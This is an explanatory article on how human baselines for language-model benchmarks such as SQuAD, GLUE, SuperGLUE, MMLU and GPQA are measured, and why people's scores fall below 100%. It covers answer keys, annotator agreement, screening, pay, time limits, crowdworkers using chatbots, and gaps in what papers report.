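# Human baselines in language-model benchmarks: how they are measured and why people do not score 100%

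## What a human score on a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a fixed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people got on the same questions. Leaderboards and charts often show it as a line. That line may be neither the mark a model has to beat nor the best score anyone could get, though readers tend to take it as one or the other. The human score is usually below 100%, sometimes far below, and the reasons have as much to do with how the makers built the test and ran the human study as with what people can do.

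### Ten sentence pairs

Suppose a researcher writes ten pairs of sentences and asks whether the sentences in each pair have the "same meaning" or a "different" one. Pair 1 ("The shop shuts at six" and "The shop closes at six") is easy, and so is pair 2 ("Most of the guests left early" and "All of the guests left early"). Pair 10 is harder ("The minister declined to comment" and "The minister said nothing").

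The researcher asks a few annotators, people who label items like these, to label all ten pairs, and stores their labels as the answer key, which papers also call "gold labels" or "ground truth". Everyone who takes the test later is scored against that key. The metric is the rule that turns the comparison into a number. Here it is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the answer matches the key. If a newly recruited person matches the key on eight pairs, the human baseline is 80%.

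Ten pairs with one type of question, one key and one metric make a subtask. Larger benchmarks bundle several subtasks and average the scores.

The 80% measures only how often one person's labels matched other people's labels. The person may have slipped on pair 4, misunderstood what the researcher meant by "same meaning", or given the right answer where the key is wrong. Each mismatch lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the reason.

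### Baseline, ceiling and perfect score

A perfect score is 100%, which means matching the answer key on every pair. The ceiling is the highest expected score that any answerer could get under a given answer key and scoring rule, and it can be lower than 100%. Suppose careful English speakers split evenly on pair 10, and the researcher used the label of whichever annotator came first as the key. Then nobody, however good at English, can expect to do better than chance on that pair. Someone who is certain to get the other nine pairs right can expect 9.5 points out of 10, so the ceiling is 95%, although anyone who also guesses pair 10 correctly will score 100%.

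This small test therefore has a human baseline of 80%, a ceiling of 95% and a perfect score of 100%, and only the baseline depends on who took the test.

Headroom is the room for improvement above the best current score, and its size depends on whether it is measured to the human baseline, the ceiling or a perfect score. A model that scores 85% on the ten pairs has no headroom by the human baseline, ten points by the ceiling and fifteen by a perfect score. Researchers have mostly used the human baseline because the ceiling is hard to know. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) concede that nobody can measure a task's true upper bound, but argue that there is no reason to expect much more headroom once systems exceed serious estimates of human performance. That is a reasonable guess when the human study was good, but it fails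 for the ten pairs, where the model has passed the person tested and could still gain ten points.

When scores crowd near the top of what a test can measure, the test no longer separates better models from worse ones. This ceiling effect is partly a matter of arithmetic. A model that improves from 80% to 81% eliminates one in twenty of its errors, as does a model that improves from 98% to 98.1%. But Bowman and Dahl point out that researchers need about a hundred times as many test questions to detect the second improvement reliably.

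### How far annotators agree

Because the answer key consists of people's labels, researchers usually check how well annotators agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can make annotators look more reliable than they are, because two people who almost always answer "same" will agree on most items even if they don't read the sentences.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

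kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows two ways a pair of annotators could agree on eight of the ten sentence pairs.

| | Labels split 50/50 | Each says "same" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "same" | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Both say "different" | 4 pairs | 0 pairs |
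| Only the first says "same" | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Only the second says "same" | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each annotator marked exactly one pair "different", but they chose different pairs. They agreed on the other eight, yet kappa is low because two people who nearly always answer "same" would be expected to agree about that often by chance. If nearly all the pairs really do mean the same, the eight agreements are correct and kappa seems too low. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, calls this combination of low kappa and high observed agreement the "kappa paradox". Kappa can also change sharply with a single answer in a small sample. It would have been 1 here if the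 second annotator had chosen the same pair as the first, which is one good reason for James's advice to report a confidence interval with it.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can also handle any number of annotators, missing labels, and graded answers, where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

### How human scores came onto leaderboards

An early and widely used example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online) to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. The researchers collected at least two extra answers to each question in the development and test sets. To calculate the human score, they treated the second answer to each question as the "human" one and marked it against the remaining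 answers, rather than giving people a separate test.

On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, a metric that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The model introduced with the benchmark had an F1 of 51.0%. People lost points mostly by including or leaving out nonessential words. If a worker marks "monsoon trough" and the answer key has "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match gives zero. F1 gives 0.67, the harmonic mean of 1 (all of the worker's words are in the key) and 0.5 (half of the key's words, ignoring "the", are in the worker's answer).

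Published human scores for SQuAD differ. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper for a competing dataset, cites a human F1 of 90.5%, which was SQuAD's own figure for the development set, and reports 80.7% from a different method. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, about thirteen points below the first human score and three below the second.

The human score used for SQuAD 1.1 was 91.22%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed it in September 2018, 25 months after the first score the report lists. (The report says people answered multiple-choice questions, but SQuAD is not multiple-choice.) By then, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) had introduced SQuAD 2.0, a harder version with over 50,000 added questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. A system with an F1 of 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. Models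 passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 in ten months.

Models also passed the human score on GLUE, a set of nine subtasks released in 2018, and did so faster. The best score at its launch was 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated the human score at 87.1 in May 2019, when the best model scored 83.9. By early July, a model had scored 88.4.

Its successor, SuperGLUE (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), appeared that same year. The researchers collected about 30 proposals for subtasks. After an initial screening, they tested the rest on people and on BERT, a strong Google model of the time, and dropped those that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT. On the eight that remained, people averaged 89.8 and the best BERT-based system 71.5, but the 18-point gap is partly a result of the selection, since the researchers had looked for subtasks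 with a gap. They took the human scores for four subtasks from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers to measure the other four.

By 2021 Bowman and Dahl judged all eight "effectively saturated". They were concerned because the winning systems still failed simple test cases for the same skills. They distinguish a task, which is a language skill, from a benchmark, which tries to measure that skill with one dataset and metric. A system can outscore people on a benchmark without having mastered the task, and a saturated benchmark will then not register later improvements.

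Their remedy has four parts. A good score should imply good performance on the task itself, the labels should be correct and unambiguous, the test should be large or hard enough to tell models apart, and it should expose harmful social bias. They reject the popular shortcut of collecting only questions that some current model gets wrong. This lowers scores, but a new model can then top the leaderboard by making different errors from the old one, without making fewer.

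*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are near the highest score observed so far and too close together to tell apart statistically. The paper distinguishes this from surpassing people, since models can score above people and still be well spread out. It rates 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

The count of 29 is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks because it depends more on how the index treats test size. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. To keep huge test sets from dominating, the index replaces the number of questions with its square root. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. If these count as 100 questions, the standard error is 4.4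 points and the index is 0.82, which is "high". With all 10,000, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. In the paper's own check, using the full number left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, though their ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92).

### Human scores in 2026

The practice is alive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still charts models as a percentage of the human baseline, and has the best of them at or above it on SuperGLUE and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It gives these human scores for other benchmarks in use:

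| Benchmark | What it tests | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 81.2% (expert validators) |
| MMMU | college-level questions with charts and diagrams | 88.6% (best expert) |
| Video-MMMU | learning from educational videos | 74.4% |
| OSWorld | jobs on a computer desktop | about 72% (computer science students) |
| GAIA | multistep questions for an assistant | 92% |
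| ClockBench | reading analog clocks | about 90% |

Models had reached 93% on GPQA Diamond by the end of 2025 and were within half a point of the best expert on MMMU by February 2026. On the other four benchmarks, the best models Stanford HAI listed still scored lower than people, but those listings date from early 2026 or before, and several generations of models have come out since.

New benchmarks define their human scores in different ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, has ten members of the public try each level and compares the number of actions a model needs with that of the upper-median player among those who finished. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the planning of AI experiments, uses the best expert attempt on each task. The "human" score on *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests building AI agents, is really that of a person with a model, because the two people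 who tried each task could use an AI assistant.

Many benchmarks have no human score. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images. It found no human baseline for 52 of them, and for about 28 more it found a score without the number of people tested.

### From people to a number

Where there is a human score, it is the product of five choices, and a different choice at any of them can change it.

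1. The makers choose the people, who may be crowdworkers, students or specialists.
2. They write instructions. For the ten sentence pairs, these might settle whether declining to comment counts as saying nothing, or leave each person to guess.
3. They fix an answer key, usually from the labels of other people, with whatever mistakes those people made.
4. They combine the answers. Three people who each miss two of the ten pairs, never the same ones, have an average of 80%. If the researcher counts only the label that most of them chose, they score 100%.
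5. They pick a metric. In MultiRC, a SuperGLUE subtask in which a question can have several correct answers, people get 81.8% by an F1 over all the answer options and 51.9% when every option for a question has to be right.

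## Who is tested and under what conditions

SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 is an average across eight subtasks, for which five research teams recruited people separately. Some earned $3.60 an hour and others almost $24, and some had to pass a practice round before their answers counted. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) collected the details of each team's study in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding).

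| Subtask | What people had to do | Who they were | Training and screening | Pay per hour | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | Annotators who were not lexicographers | None described | Not stated | 80.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | Four native speakers | None described | Not stated | 81.8 |
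| RTE | Decide whether one statement follows from another | Crowdworkers on the platform Hybrid | 20 practice items, at least 65% right | $17 ($7.60 in training) | 93.6 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article | 2,257 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs | Guidelines for newcomers; at least 50 earlier jobs, with 95% accepted | $3.60 | 91.7 |
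| BoolQ, CommitmentBank, COPA, WSC | Answer questions about short texts | Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk | Up to 30 practice items, with a score at or above the median | $23.75 | 89.0, 95.8, 100, 100 |

The WiC annotators labeled 300 items without a list of each word's senses. They had to decide how far two uses of a word must differ to count as different senses, which is the kind of judgment lexicographers make professionally. Their scores all fell between 79% and 82%, so one careless annotator does not explain the low average. Lexicographers, or the same annotators with a dictionary, might have scored higher, but the study tested neither.

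### Screening and training

Screening raises the human score by removing people who would have lowered it, and the size of the increase depends on how strict the screening is. The ReCoRD team screened workers only on their work history. A worker with 95% of earlier jobs accepted may never have done a job that involved reading news articles.

For RTE, Nangia and Bowman required workers to get at least 13 of 20 practice items right. RTE has two possible answers, so someone who guessed every time would have about a 13% chance of passing, compared with 97% for someone who is right 80% of the time. Nangia and Bowman set the bar low because the platform could not fully prevent workers from looking at the correct labels and then changing their answers.

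SuperGLUE used a stricter rule for the four subtasks for which it collected its own human scores. It admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in practice, which can exclude up to half of those who try. But a worker could qualify after five practice items, which are too few to measure accuracy reliably. If the median is 80%, a worker who is right only 70% of the time has a 53% chance of reaching it on five items and a 16% chance on thirty. The instructions also told workers to check the correct label before they submitted their own, so they may have had the same opportunity as the RTE workers to improve their practice scores.

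A score obtained after screening describes only the people who passed. If a chart labels it "human", readers may take it for an ordinary person's score, which would probably be lower.

Wang and colleagues also used the practice items to train workers. They gave workers instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, and showed them the correct label after each practice item. For CommitmentBank, where people judge how sure a speaker is that something is true, they took the practice items from the part of the data on which earlier annotators had agreed least, so the practice was harder than the test. This training should raise scores, since workers learn which labels count as correct in borderline cases, but the size of the effect is unknown because the researchers did not test untrained workers on the same items.

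On some tasks considered for SuperGLUE, brief training was not enough for people to outscore BERT. Crowdworkers got 84% on PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two very similar sentences mean the same thing, and BERT got 91.9%. On a set of insincere questions from Quora, people had an F1 of 66.7 and BERT 67.2. Wang and colleagues left both tasks out of SuperGLUE, which kept two low human scores out of the average. They described these scores as conservative and said that they depended on the clarity of the instructions and on the workers' engagement and ability.

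### Pay

Low pay may be one reason people do badly. Requesters on crowdwork sites usually pay by the item, so a low rate encourages workers to rush, and someone who earns $3.60 an hour has little reason to read a news article twice. Declerck and colleagues suggest that ReCoRD's pay rate could be one reason why models outscore people there by several points. They also suggest that pay might explain the human errors on MultiRC, although they do not know what that subtask paid.

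They did not test either suggestion, and the SuperGLUE figures give little support to either. Workers on ReCoRD, at $3.60 an hour, scored 91.7. Workers on BoolQ, at $23.75, scored 89.0, while workers on COPA and WSC scored 100 at the same rate. The subtasks differ in difficulty, metric and number of people per item, so these comparisons can't show that pay is unimportant either. A proper test would give randomly chosen groups the same items at different rates of pay.

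The pay rates are approximate. The $17 listed for RTE is Nangia and Bowman's average over the nine GLUE subtasks, each of which had its own pay rate. The $23.75 is an estimate from TurkerView, a site where crowdworkers review jobs.

### Time limits and tools

SQuAD advised its workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. SQuAD 2.0 advised a minute per question, so the people behind its human score had more than twice as long. They also had to consider whether each question could be answered at all.

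Kang and colleagues measured the effect of viewing time. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and recruited 100 people online. Participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds, which is usually too short for them to move their eyes, and others for as long as they liked. They read some questions only after seeing the image, and others both before and after.

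| | Question only after the image | Question also before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Scores under the best and worst conditions differ by 14 points overall and by as much as 24 on a single benchmark. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who glimpsed the image before reading the question, but only 6 beat the people who knew the question and took their time. An 80-millisecond glimpse is far harsher than any time limit a reading test is likely to have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text. But the experiment holds the questions and the pool of people constant, unlike the comparisons between SuperGLUE subtasks.

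Tools can matter at least as much as time. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, people got at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the published score covers the whole benchmark in its original format. But the most likely reason for the gap is that the experiment showed the images at a fixed size on the screen, so some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

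### Laypeople and specialists

CoLA is the GLUE subtask in which people judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. It is scored by Matthews correlation, where 100 is a perfect match with the answer key and 0 is no relation to it. Crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study scored 71.3. Both figures come from majority votes of five people. Nangia and Bowman attribute the difference to expertise and see it as evidence that their human scores for GLUE are conservative.

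That is plausible, especially since the sentences and labels in CoLA come from publications by linguists. But the evidence is weak, because the doctoral students judged only 200 sentences and the crowdworkers a separate sample of 500. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is roughly six points, so a gap of 4.9 points could easily be due to chance.

MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law, has two human scores that are 55 points apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports the lower score, 34.5%, for Mechanical Turk workers without specialist knowledge. Every question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. A person who knew about one answer in eight and guessed the rest would score 34.5%.

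The higher score, 89.8%, is an estimate, and no group of people took the test to produce it. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams. Where Hendrycks and colleagues could find out how well candidates did on the real exam, they used the 95th-percentile score, which only one candidate in twenty exceeds. For the US medical licensing exams this is about 87%. Where they had no such information, they made what they call an educated guess. They explain this in the paper, but a chart that prints "human expert: 89.8%" leaves it out, and the decimal place suggests more precision than the method can have.

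The choice between the two scores mattered from the start because GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, scored 43.9%, which was nine points above the crowdworkers and 46 points below the estimate for experts.

For GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, researchers did test specialists. According to a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after correcting for mistakes the experts identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average. MMLU's crowdworkers scored almost the same, but for a different reason. Researchers wrote the GPQA questions so that a web search would not answer them, and recruited capable non-specialists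 to check that they had succeeded.

Model developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected partly by how people scored on them. A question qualified if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. If this rule had been applied strictly, those experts would have scored 100%. Their published score is 81.2%, so some questions must have qualified under a looser rule. The selection still raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score. A new group of equally good experts would probably do worse than the first, because some of the first group's correct answers were lucky.

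BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors, has both an average and a best human score. Its organizers had a team of human experts do the tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Most later work uses BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average rater. The selection also excluded any task that lacked a human score, had fewer than 103 examples, or used a more complicated metric than multiple choice or exact match, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). Suzgun and colleagues introduced the subset in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), where they report scores of 67.7% for the average rater and 94.4% for the best.

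| Benchmark | People | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowdworkers | 34.5% | Measured |
| MMLU | Experts | 89.8% | Estimated from exam results and guesses |
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | Measured |
| GPQA | Experts in the question's field | 65% | Measured |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Average rater | 67.7% | Measured |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Best rater | 94.4% | Measured, taking the best score on each task |

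The 94.4% may not be any one person's score, since different raters can be the best on different tasks. Luck also inflates it. Suppose ten people each answer 20 questions, each with an 80% chance of getting any question right. The highest of their ten scores will average about 93%, even though they are all equally good. The more people take a test and the shorter it is, the more the highest score overstates how well the best person would usually do.

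A model can be well above the average rater and well below the best one, so readers need to know which one a claim refers to. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, did as well as or better than "the human" on 17 of the 23 tasks, which could mean either the average rater or the best one. The same ambiguity affects claims about today's models, which are far stronger.

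### Tests that cover more fields than one person knows

On a test like MMLU, no individual's score comes close to showing what people know. Suppose a tax lawyer gets 90% in one of the 57 subjects and does as well as the crowdworkers in the other 56. If every subject counts equally, her overall score is

(90 + 56 × 34.5) / 57 ≈ 35.5%

A lawyer's years of study add only one point to the crowdworkers' overall score of 34.5%. A model that gets 60% in every subject beats her by more than 24 points overall, even though she is still the better person to ask about tax. People specialize because nobody has time to learn everything, while a language model learns from text on all 57 subjects. A test that covers so many subjects rewards breadth, which is a real ability but one that human education hardly aims to develop.

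The 89.8% estimate for MMLU is based on an imagined panel with a 95th-percentile candidate for each exam. This is a more demanding comparison than any single person could provide, but it isn't a ceiling, because one candidate in twenty does better than the 95th percentile. A panel of the best person in each subject would score higher. Errors in MMLU's answer key do limit the highest possible score, but they affect crowdworkers, panels and models alike and have nothing to do with how much people know.

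The same applies on a smaller scale to GPQA. Its experts answered questions in their own fields, so the 65% is the combined score of specialists in different subjects. A physicist who took the whole test would answer the biology questions as a skilled non-expert. A model that scores above 65% on the whole test has done something that probably no individual could do, but it may not outscore the best physicist on the physics questions.

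### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers who hire people online have had to consider that some of the answers may come from a model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often this happens in surveys. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform that specializes in research participants. The survey was about drones and privacy and included open-ended questions. The researchers recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs to judge whether a participant had written at least one answer with a model's help.

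In the basic five-minute version, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk were flagged. All of them had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, a stricter requirement than the one for ReCoRD, so requiring a good work history does little to keep such participants out. Attention checks, which are simple questions that catch people who are not reading, don't help much either because language models usually pass them.

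Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they flagged nobody, compared with four people when they did not ask. But each version had only about 50 participants, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead of making the request, and the quality of the answers fell. They had no independent way of knowing who had used a model, so all the percentages depend on how well the traces reveal AI use.

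Earlier estimates of how many online participants use language models vary widely. In one study that Xu and Malkin review, an estimated 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model to summarize texts. In another, 34% of online survey participants said they had used one.

These figures are for written answers. Most benchmark items only require a click, which leaves no pasted text to detect, so the same methods would catch fewer people. Participants may also be more tempted to use a chatbot on benchmark questions, which have right answers that it can often supply, than on survey questions about their own opinions.

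When workers copy a chatbot's answers, the human baseline moves toward the chatbot's score. Suppose people get 80% on a test without help, and a popular chatbot gets 95%. If 8% of the workers copy the chatbot's answers, the human score becomes 81.2%. If 83.7% of them do, it becomes 92.6%. On a test that people find easy and chatbots find hard, copying would lower the human score instead. In both cases, a comparison meant to be between people and models becomes partly one between two models.

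The human scores for GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU date from before ChatGPT, so they aren't affected by participants using chatbots to answer. Newer scores might be, unless the researchers watched people work or had another way to check. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, explicitly telling participants the rules on AI use, and adding attention checks that people must answer in writing. None of their participants had an AI agent fill in the survey, but such agents were not yet widely available in the summer of 2025.

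### What papers disclose

Readers can allow for these influences only if papers report them, and papers often don't. Of the 49 papers on image-question benchmarks in which Kang and colleagues found a human baseline, one stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that this is a gap in documentation and that the human studies themselves may have been careful. But without these details, nobody can repeat the studies under the same conditions or tell whether a model had an easier or harder test than the people did.

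Papers on language have similar gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers from major conferences and one journal between 2018 and 2025 (NLP is natural language processing). The papers describe 2,667 separate jobs that people did, such as labeling a dataset or rating a model's output. The shares that reported various details were:

| Detail | Share of annotation jobs |
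|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited people | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| The guidelines themselves | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report who the annotators were, such as crowdworkers or students, but not whether anyone trained them or how well they knew the language. Leaving out how well they knew the language is a serious omission when the benchmark tests English.

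Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract these details. On a hand-checked sample, the model agreed with the final labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 and 0.59, respectively). Few of the 2,667 jobs measured human performance, so the table describes annotation practice in the field more than human baselines. The true shares may also be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers probably document it better than most.

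In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial jump when the checklist was introduced.

A second review, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), uses a stricter list and covers a narrower subject, people who judge long texts written by models. Mei, Hsu and colleagues checked 284 papers by hand for 20 details, of which the median paper reported seven. Only 29% mentioned payment, and 65% gave no information about the recruitment platform. These judges are not human baselines, but the researchers who run such studies publish at the same conferences and follow the same customs as those who measure human baselines.

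The most specific requirements for human baselines come from work on dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models, starting with tests of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. If a company compares its model with people, the report should state:

- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the company recruited them
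- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how much time they had, how much they used, which resources they could consult, and what gave them a reason to try hard

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for this much because people, like models, can score below their ability when the conditions are poor. A baseline that is too low makes a model look more capable relative to experts than it is, which in a safety report exaggerates the danger. Their sample text describes an imaginary study that gives 15 experts eight hours, internet access without AI assistants, and $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The hourly rate is more than fifty times what the ReCoRD workers earned.

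*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared this standard, then new, with reports from three leading developers from spring 2025. Each developer gave several of the recommended details about its tests, but many appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

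## What the people are told: guidelines and a dataset's own definitions

Quora Question Pairs is a GLUE subtask in which people judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. According to its answer key, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" are duplicates, but "Which European countries provide mostly free university education to Indian citizen?" and "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" are not. In each pair, one question is a narrower version of the other, and nothing in ordinary English justifies treating the two pairs differently. Someone who understands all four questions and calls both pairs duplicates, or neither, therefore gets one pair wrong.

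Specialists can run into the same problem. The NCBI Disease Corpus is a set of medical abstracts in which annotators marked every mention of a disease, including "tumor" and "broad great toes". According to *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025), the project based its definition of a disease on two reference works. One of them, the medical vocabulary MeSH, lists "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms. A doctor who thinks of a tumor as a mass of tissue, and of cancer as the disease, would skip "tumor" and lose points. The definition also depends on when the annotators worked. "Adenomatous polyposis coli" can refer to a disease or to the gene behind it. The corpus counts it as a disease mention, but Kim and colleagues think experts would probably label it as a gene today.

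In a benchmark, ordinary terms such as "duplicate", "disease", "toxic" and "same sense" mean whatever the makers of the answer key took them to mean. People who take the test can learn these meanings from annotation guidelines. Without good guidelines, a human score partly measures how well people guess the meanings.

### Twenty practice items and a page of instructions

The workers who produced GLUE's human score of 87.1 had to learn each subtask's definitions quickly, from a short explanation of the labels with at least one example, followed by 20 practice items with the correct answers. Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 test items at random from each subtask (145 for WNLI, which has only 147) and had five workers label each one.

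The researchers took the majority vote as the human answer. On MultiNLI, which has three possible labels, about 2% of items ended in a tie, and they chose whichever label was more common in the development set. On the one subtask with graded answers, they took the average. GLUE keeps its test labels secret, so they sent the results to the organizers for scoring.

Instructions for laypeople can change a definition slightly. CoLA's labels record whether linguists find a sentence grammatically acceptable. Nangia and Bowman asked workers to judge whether the speaker was a native speaker of English, and gave "The problem perceives easily" as an example of a sentence that might not come from one. The two questions usually have the same answer, but not always, because learners say many acceptable sentences and linguists invent unacceptable ones that no learner would produce.

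People outscored both BERT and BigBird, an improved version of BERT, on six of the nine subtasks. They lost on Quora Question Pairs, on MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and on QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). They did worst on the Quora pairs, with an F1 of 59.5 against BERT's 72.1.

F1 is stricter than accuracy here because it gives no credit for recognizing that two questions are different. The workers' accuracy was 80.4%, so their majority votes matched the key on 402 of the 500 pairs. An F1 of 59.5 means that only 72 of those 402 were duplicates:

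F1 = 2 × 72 / (2 × 72 + 98 mistakes) ≈ 59.5%

Nangia and Bowman report that they struggled to write short instructions that matched Quora's labels. They did not have the material that the dataset's makers had used, and could not infer a simple rule from the data. They print 25 random pairs, of which 11 are duplicates, so a worker's 20 practice items would have included about nine duplicates. A worker would struggle to tell from nine examples how much narrower one question can be than the other and still count as a duplicate. BERT was trained on 364,000 labeled pairs, enough to learn regularities that nobody had written down.

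### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman tested this explanation in two ways. First, they looked only at the unanimous subset, the items on which all five workers gave the same label. This should remove items that the instructions left unclear, along with items that are hard for any reader. BERT had learned the labels from thousands of examples, so unclear instructions should not have affected it. If unclear instructions had held people back, people's scores should rise more than BERT's on this subset.

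| | People, all sampled items | BERT, whole test set | People, unanimous subset | BERT, unanimous subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |
| Quora Question Pairs (F1) | 59.5 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 78.0 |
| MRPC (F1) | 86.3 | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |

People did gain more, overtaking BERT on MRPC and QNLI and coming within four points of it on the Quora pairs. Nangia and Bowman write that the average gap widened by 3.1 points, but according to the averages in their table it grew from 6.6 to 10.2, or by 3.6 points.

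Some of this gain would appear even if the instructions were perfect, because people's votes determine which items are kept. If every item has two possible labels and is equally difficult, and each worker independently gets 80% of them right, the majority of five workers is right on 94.2% of all items. All five are right on 32.8% of the items and all five are wrong on 0.03%, so the human score on the unanimous items is 99.9%, almost six points higher. A model that makes its mistakes on different items gains nothing from this selection.

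The remaining mistakes are better evidence. People were 89.4% accurate on the unanimous Quora pairs, so all five workers contradicted the key on more than one pair in ten. Carelessness alone, as in the example above, would have caused this on about one unanimous pair in a thousand. The workers more likely shared an everyday idea of a duplicate question that differs from Quora's, although the key may be wrong on some of these pairs.

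Declerck and colleagues found that on some subtasks models scored lower on the unanimous subset than on the whole test. They suspect that the models had learned quirks of the dataset. The figures support this only weakly. BERT's accuracy on WNLI fell from 65.1% to 59.3%, but no system at the time did better on WNLI than one that always gave the most common label. If BERT was doing the same, its score fell only because that label was less common in the subset. On the subtask with graded answers, one of BERT's two correlations with the key fell and the other rose.

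### BERT with fewer examples

For the second check, Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on fewer examples, to bring it closer to the workers' situation.

| | People | BERT, all training examples | BERT, up to 5,000 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs (F1) | 59.5 | 72.1 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| MRPC (F1) | 86.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 84.3 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI (accuracy) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 76.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
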